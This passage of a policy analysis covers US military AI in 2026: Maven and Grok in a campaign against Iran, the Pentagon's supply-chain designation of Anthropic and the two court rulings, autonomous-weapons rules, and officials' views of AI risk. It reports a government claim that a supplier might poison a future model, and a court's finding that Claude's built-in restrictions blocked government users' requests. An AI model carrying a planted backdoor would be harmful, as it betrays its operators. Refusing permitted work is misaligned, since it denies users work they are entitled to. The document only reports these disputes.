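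It is unclear whether the CDAO finished the benchmarks or whether the clause reached every new contract on time. Contracts are hard to check from outside. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It is also unclear whether the 2020 principles still apply. Hegseth neither named nor revoked them, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. He set no deadline, and the result of that review is not publicly established. The principles may therefore remain formally in force, but subject to an instruction that favours speed wherever the two conflict.

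### The evidence from Iran

Stanley's main evidence that the approach works is Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. He told the House subcommittee on 14 May that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains. The system also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests which munitions to use.

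Stanley said targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not explain how the two measures relate.

His other well-known figure comes from a sworn declaration that the Justice Department filed on 15 June. In it, he credited Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with helping US forces to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first 96 hours of the war. The declaration was part of a lawsuit that the civil rights group NAACP had brought over 27 gas turbines that power xAI's data centres, alleging that the company lacked the necessary permits. C4ISRNET (2026) reported that the government wanted the case dismissed on grounds that included national security, so Stanley had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance. He did not describe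 how operators had used it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the forces were also using Anthropic's products in the campaign, so the figure does not measure Grok's separate contribution.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes, is evidence of volume and speed, but it does not show how many strikes hit the wrong target or how many civilians they killed. Stanley mostly reported what Hegseth had told his office to count, and the testimony has no figures on either. The White House maintained that all the targets were legitimate, but the *New York Times* and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. To judge these competing accounts, Congress would need to know the error rate, how often officers rejected the software's suggestions, and how both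 compare with earlier campaigns.

The figures are also weak evidence for the January policy in particular. Stanley traced Maven's success to seven years of work that began in 2017, when engineers sat with analysts to learn how they made decisions. Much of that work came after the Pentagon adopted its ethics principles, and the war began only weeks after Hegseth signed the memo. A supporter of the principles could cite the same 13,000 targets as a sign that the principles had not held the forces back.

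Stanley had better evidence that administration had become faster. Some contracts that used to take years now take as little as 45 days. GenAI.mil had grown to over 1.2 million users by May, but only about 30,000 people had received training, or roughly one for every forty users. Training matters less for summarising emails than for using AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision, and users had deployed more than 60,000 of these agents.

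### The dispute with Anthropic

The most serious challenge to the policy came from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and refused the clause. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company had received a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and permitted offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

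The quarrel began before the memo. During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Michael.

Anthropic argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency might lawfully obtain millions of scattered records, then use AI to assemble them into a file on almost anyone. This challenges the Pentagon's central position, because a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law has a gap. The Pentagon can reply that Congress should close such gaps and that a supplier has no mandate to do so.

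Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare on practical grounds. It believed Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A use can be lawful and still be beyond a model's ability. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the military has to discover such limits through its own testing, yet Hegseth counted testing among the possible blockers.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic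 as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

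The formal designations, dated 3 March, rested on two laws. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received one before. The older law, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. It gives him no power over a contractor's unrelated business.

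Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a "black box" that a hostile company might disable or alter during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

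Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. The injunction left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

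The Pentagon's best argument was about its dependence on Anthropic. In a declaration to Lin's court, Michael recalled a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. No commander would want to phone a company during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy or had acted to stop that use. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the use.

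Lin made her final ruling on 27 August. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not their true concern and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found nothing to suggest that it would, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government had also kept working with the company. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

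She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She granted a permanent injunction. But she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she confirmed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an operation abroad. The majority found that the Pentagon had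 acted over an essential contract term, not Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Katsas wrote that it was for the president and the secretary to "balance the competing risks".

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges interpreted much the same events very differently. Lin had examined one case in which Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Katsas is right that a buyer cannot learn a model's trained behaviour from the contract, but that is true of every supplier's model, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" systems.

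The Pentagon has the stronger argument on who decides. It can insist on its terms and buy elsewhere if a company refuses them. The designation is harder to defend, because the Pentagon did not need it to get its way. Anthropic's lawyer made this point at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude. Neither ruling depended on whether existing law adequately limits AI surveillance or autonomous weapons.

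Enforcing the clause also took time. Stanley said in March that it would take more than a month just to start replacing Claude in the Iran campaign. Officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so replacing a model that Hegseth had called exquisite would take about seven months. The designation also covers Anthropic's newer models, despite the 30-day target. Hegseth may reasonably have feared that other suppliers would demand exceptions if Anthropic got one, but in this case he put control over suppliers ahead of speed.

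Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The ban on Claude in military systems remains in force, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott by contractors.

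## Where officials differ on autonomous weapons and AI risk

Defence ministries set their own limits on how much a machine may decide in choosing whom to attack. Their officials' statements are easy to misread because "human involvement" can mean many things.

Radha Plumb took one of the firmest American positions on autonomous weapons in January 2025, her last month as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. She told TechCrunch that, for reasons of reliability and ethics, the Pentagon would "always have humans involved in the decision to employ force". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on X in February 2026 that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the AI office, told the *All-In* podcast that he needed a supplier willing to work with him on autonomous weapons.

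All three statements can be true if a person's order for drones to destroy any tanks they find in a valley counts as "the decision to employ force". They conflict if that decision requires a person to choose each tank.

It is unclear whether Cameron Stanley, the current US AI chief, has taken a public position of his own on this. The same is true of his counterparts Bertrand Rondepierre in France, Rachel Singleton in the UK, Ross Ermel in Canada and Mike Moroney in Australia. The allied positions below therefore come from governments, ministers and advisers.

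### What must stay with a human

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the Pentagon had not required a "human in the loop" before that either.

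The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats defend the omission on the grounds that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of an anti-drone system, which may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city in search of a target. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had explained neither what level of judgment is appropriate nor who decides. The complaint is fair because it is hard to show that anyone has broken a rule whose main term has no fixed meaning.

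The directive sets out a procedure instead of a definition. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second set of approvals is required before the forces can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

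The reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a legal review, realistic tests and, before fielding, proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

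Many systems never reach these reviewers. The directive exempts "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons. It also does not cover cyber weapons or software that is not part of a weapon, and such software probably includes much of what Maven does. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

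Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the AI chief evaluates the AI in these weapons, issues guidance on testing, advises the defense secretary and sends a representative to the working group that supports the reviewers, but has no vote in the review. Michael does have a vote, as under secretary for research and engineering. He must judge whether an autonomous weapon is ready for development while also running the board that Hegseth created to remove barriers to AI.

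It is not publicly known how demanding the review is in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When the group asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons.

The allied positions vary in date and authority:

| Country or body | Position | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| UK | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Ministry policy, June 2022 |
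| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; partly autonomous ones acceptable under conditions | Armed forces minister Florence Parly's speech at Saclay, April 2019; defence ethics committee's opinion, April 2021 |
| Germany | Rejection of lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control | Coalition agreement, 2021 (the government has since changed) |
| Canada | "Appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force | Defence policy, 2017 |
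| Australia | Control through a series of checks, from design to use | Paper for UN talks, 2019 |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility for AI in general | Principles, October 2021 |

The British phrase sounds stricter than the American one, but the ministry explained that involvement could mean either live supervision or limits that people set before launch. The French ethics committee drew a clearer line, advising France to renounce fully autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that can change their own operating rules, beyond the framework their commanders gave them, and attack without any assessment by those commanders. The proposed ban is narrow, since few commanders would want such a weapon. The committee accepted partly autonomous weapons, which may find and even attack targets within limits that commanders set and control.

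Allies have also disagreed over how to regulate autonomous weapons internationally. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European countries proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. In 2023, Australia, Canada and the UK joined the US and others in a proposal that relied on existing humanitarian law. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the wordings used by Australia's partners as three formulations on "one legal substrate". The partners do share a legal basis, but armies can apply the same law and still give their machines different degrees of autonomy.

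### A swarm that loses its radio link

Suppose an army sends twenty armed drones against enemy tanks, and jamming cuts the drones' radio link after ten minutes. Nobody can then view their sensor feeds or call them back.

Under the US directive, the drones' classification depends largely on the operator's order. If the operator selected a particular column of tanks, the drones are semi-autonomous. They may attack that column, and the weapon would not have needed senior review. If the order was to destroy any tank of a certain model within a ten-kilometre square, the drones are autonomous, because a model of tank is a class of target and not a specific group. The weapon needs senior approval, and the drones may attack with that approval. They must break off if they cannot finish within the square or the time allowed, since they have no way to ask for further input.

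The Lieber Institute commentary says the American standard requires operators to be able to intervene and override when necessary. The directive is looser. It treats weapons that operators can override as one kind of autonomous weapon, so there may be others that they cannot override. It does call for the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways, and a swarm without a link to its operators would have to disengage automatically.

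British policy could permit the same attack if the limits set before launch were enough for the setting, as they might be in an empty desert but not in a farming district full of tractors. The French committee would also accept it if the drones stayed within their commander's framework. The Canadian and NATO wordings are too general to settle whether the attack would be allowed. A German lawyer could argue either way about whether a swarm is "completely" outside human control if a person launched it within set limits but nobody can recall it.

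The answers differ more if the drones are programmed to widen their own search when they find no tanks. The French committee would probably class them as fully autonomous and rule them out. American reviewers would have to ask whether the commander had intended to give the drones that freedom, though the deputy secretary could waive the review in an emergency. If the drones hunted soldiers, the disagreement would instead be between the ministries and campaigners. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which none of the positions in the table does.

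### Whether US policy has changed

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) contends that Hegseth's January memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) disagrees, noting that Hegseth did not explicitly rescind the existing policy, though the article calls the standard "meaningful human control", a phrase that many other governments use but the US has refused to adopt.

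Defense One is right on the main point. Hegseth never mentioned Directive 3000.09, so he did not cancel it. The Lieber Institute reports that American diplomats in Geneva that March continued to defend "appropriate levels of human judgment", rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". On 5 June, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which implies that it was still in force.

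Human Rights Watch still has reason to worry. Michael's board could in theory waive the directive's requirements without using the directive's emergency procedure, just as it could waive the ethics principles. Trump also did not tell Hegseth to keep the wording on human judgment. He asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and he wanted AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. Read literally, that definition would exclude the swarm without a radio link, but he did not specify whether control must last throughout an attack.

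Trump allowed 90 days for the update, until about 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had previously had no fixed revision cycle. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, thought the schedule was too short to study the risks to American troops. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, he warned that a serious accident could lead an ally to withdraw access to its bases or airspace, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He added that an enemy might cause such an accident deliberately by tricking a weapon that the Pentagon had rushed into service. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

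The revisers also have to decide what counts as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the present definitions. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. This could close a gap in the current rules, under which software that finds and ranks thousands of targets may escape senior review because a person approves each strike, however briefly.

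It is unclear whether Hegseth met the September deadline. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is the latest known version. That text incorporates the Pentagon's five AI ethics principles, so they remain in the published weapons rules even though their wider status is uncertain.

The Pentagon has gone ahead with preparations to use more of these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and its planners want to name a commander by 7 January and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

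Congress could prevent any Pentagon board from waiving the human judgment rule by writing it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to do this in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision on "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

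For the drone swarm, these requirements might be stricter than the directive, depending on whether operators must be able to stop the swarm at every moment or only while the link works. They would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's much looser version directed the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive, but left most of the details to the Pentagon. Committee approval did not make the Senate provisions law, and it is not publicly established whether they survived the later negotiations.

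International talks have not produced a binding rule either. The 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). More than 100 states wanted a new law, but the convention works by consensus and Russia objected, according to a *Guardian* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The parties agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. The US had opposed a binding treaty for years, so the outcome does not require it to change its policy.

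### Which AI risks officials name

Hegseth and Stanley have put the most emphasis on the risk of falling behind rivals, but earlier officials worried about it too. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, told reporters in August 2019 that he did not want a future in which adversaries had a fully AI-enabled force and the US did not. He also favoured ethics principles, so fear of falling behind does not by itself lead to Hegseth's policy. Shanahan and Hegseth differ over how much unreliability to accept in return for speed.

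Craig Martell worried more about people believing AI output. In May 2023, as chief digital and AI officer, he told the TechNet Cyber conference in Baltimore that he was "scared to death" of how people might use generative AI. He said chatbots write fluently and authoritatively, so people believe them even when they are wrong, which also makes them useful for disinformation. That August, he asked hackers at the DEF CON conference to show the Pentagon how the models break, so it could judge when they were good enough to use.

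The models have improved enormously since 2023, so a warning about that year's chatbots is not evidence about today's. But his point about trust does not depend on a particular error rate, because people may check a tool less carefully as it gets better and then miss the mistakes it still makes. In February 2026 Shanahan, by then retired, was similarly cautious about weapons. He called Anthropic's two restrictions reasonable and wrote on social media that large language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons.

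Israel's war in Gaza offers some evidence of what happens when people must approve targets quickly. Operators of an Israeli system called Lavender reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each suggested target, and about 10 per cent of its suggestions were wrong, according to the Lieber Institute. These figures show that a person can approve every strike and still exercise very little judgment, which is a problem for all the wordings in the table. They do not show how US officers behaved in Iran, because American systems and rules differ.

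A more recent concern is dependence on suppliers. Vinh X. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026 that the US relies on technology it "cannot easily walk away from". Trump's memorandum addresses a similar concern by ordering agencies to make sure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on.

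Loss of control gets less attention, and officials often mean different things by it. In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, it meant an outsider taking over a weapon. The Pentagon removed those words in 2023, and an official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that this was "for technical accuracy". The 2023 text still requires protection against interference. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is closer to the risk of "imperfect alignment" that Hegseth ranked below the risk of delay.

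Officials are most cautious about nuclear weapons. At a Georgetown University conference in September 2019, Shanahan said that nobody was a stronger supporter of military AI than he was, but that nuclear command and control gave him pause. The British government promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. The US Senate committee's bill would forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill, as Liang reports. Under the committee's bill, a president could therefore make the final decision without AI but choose from a list of targets that AI had drawn up.
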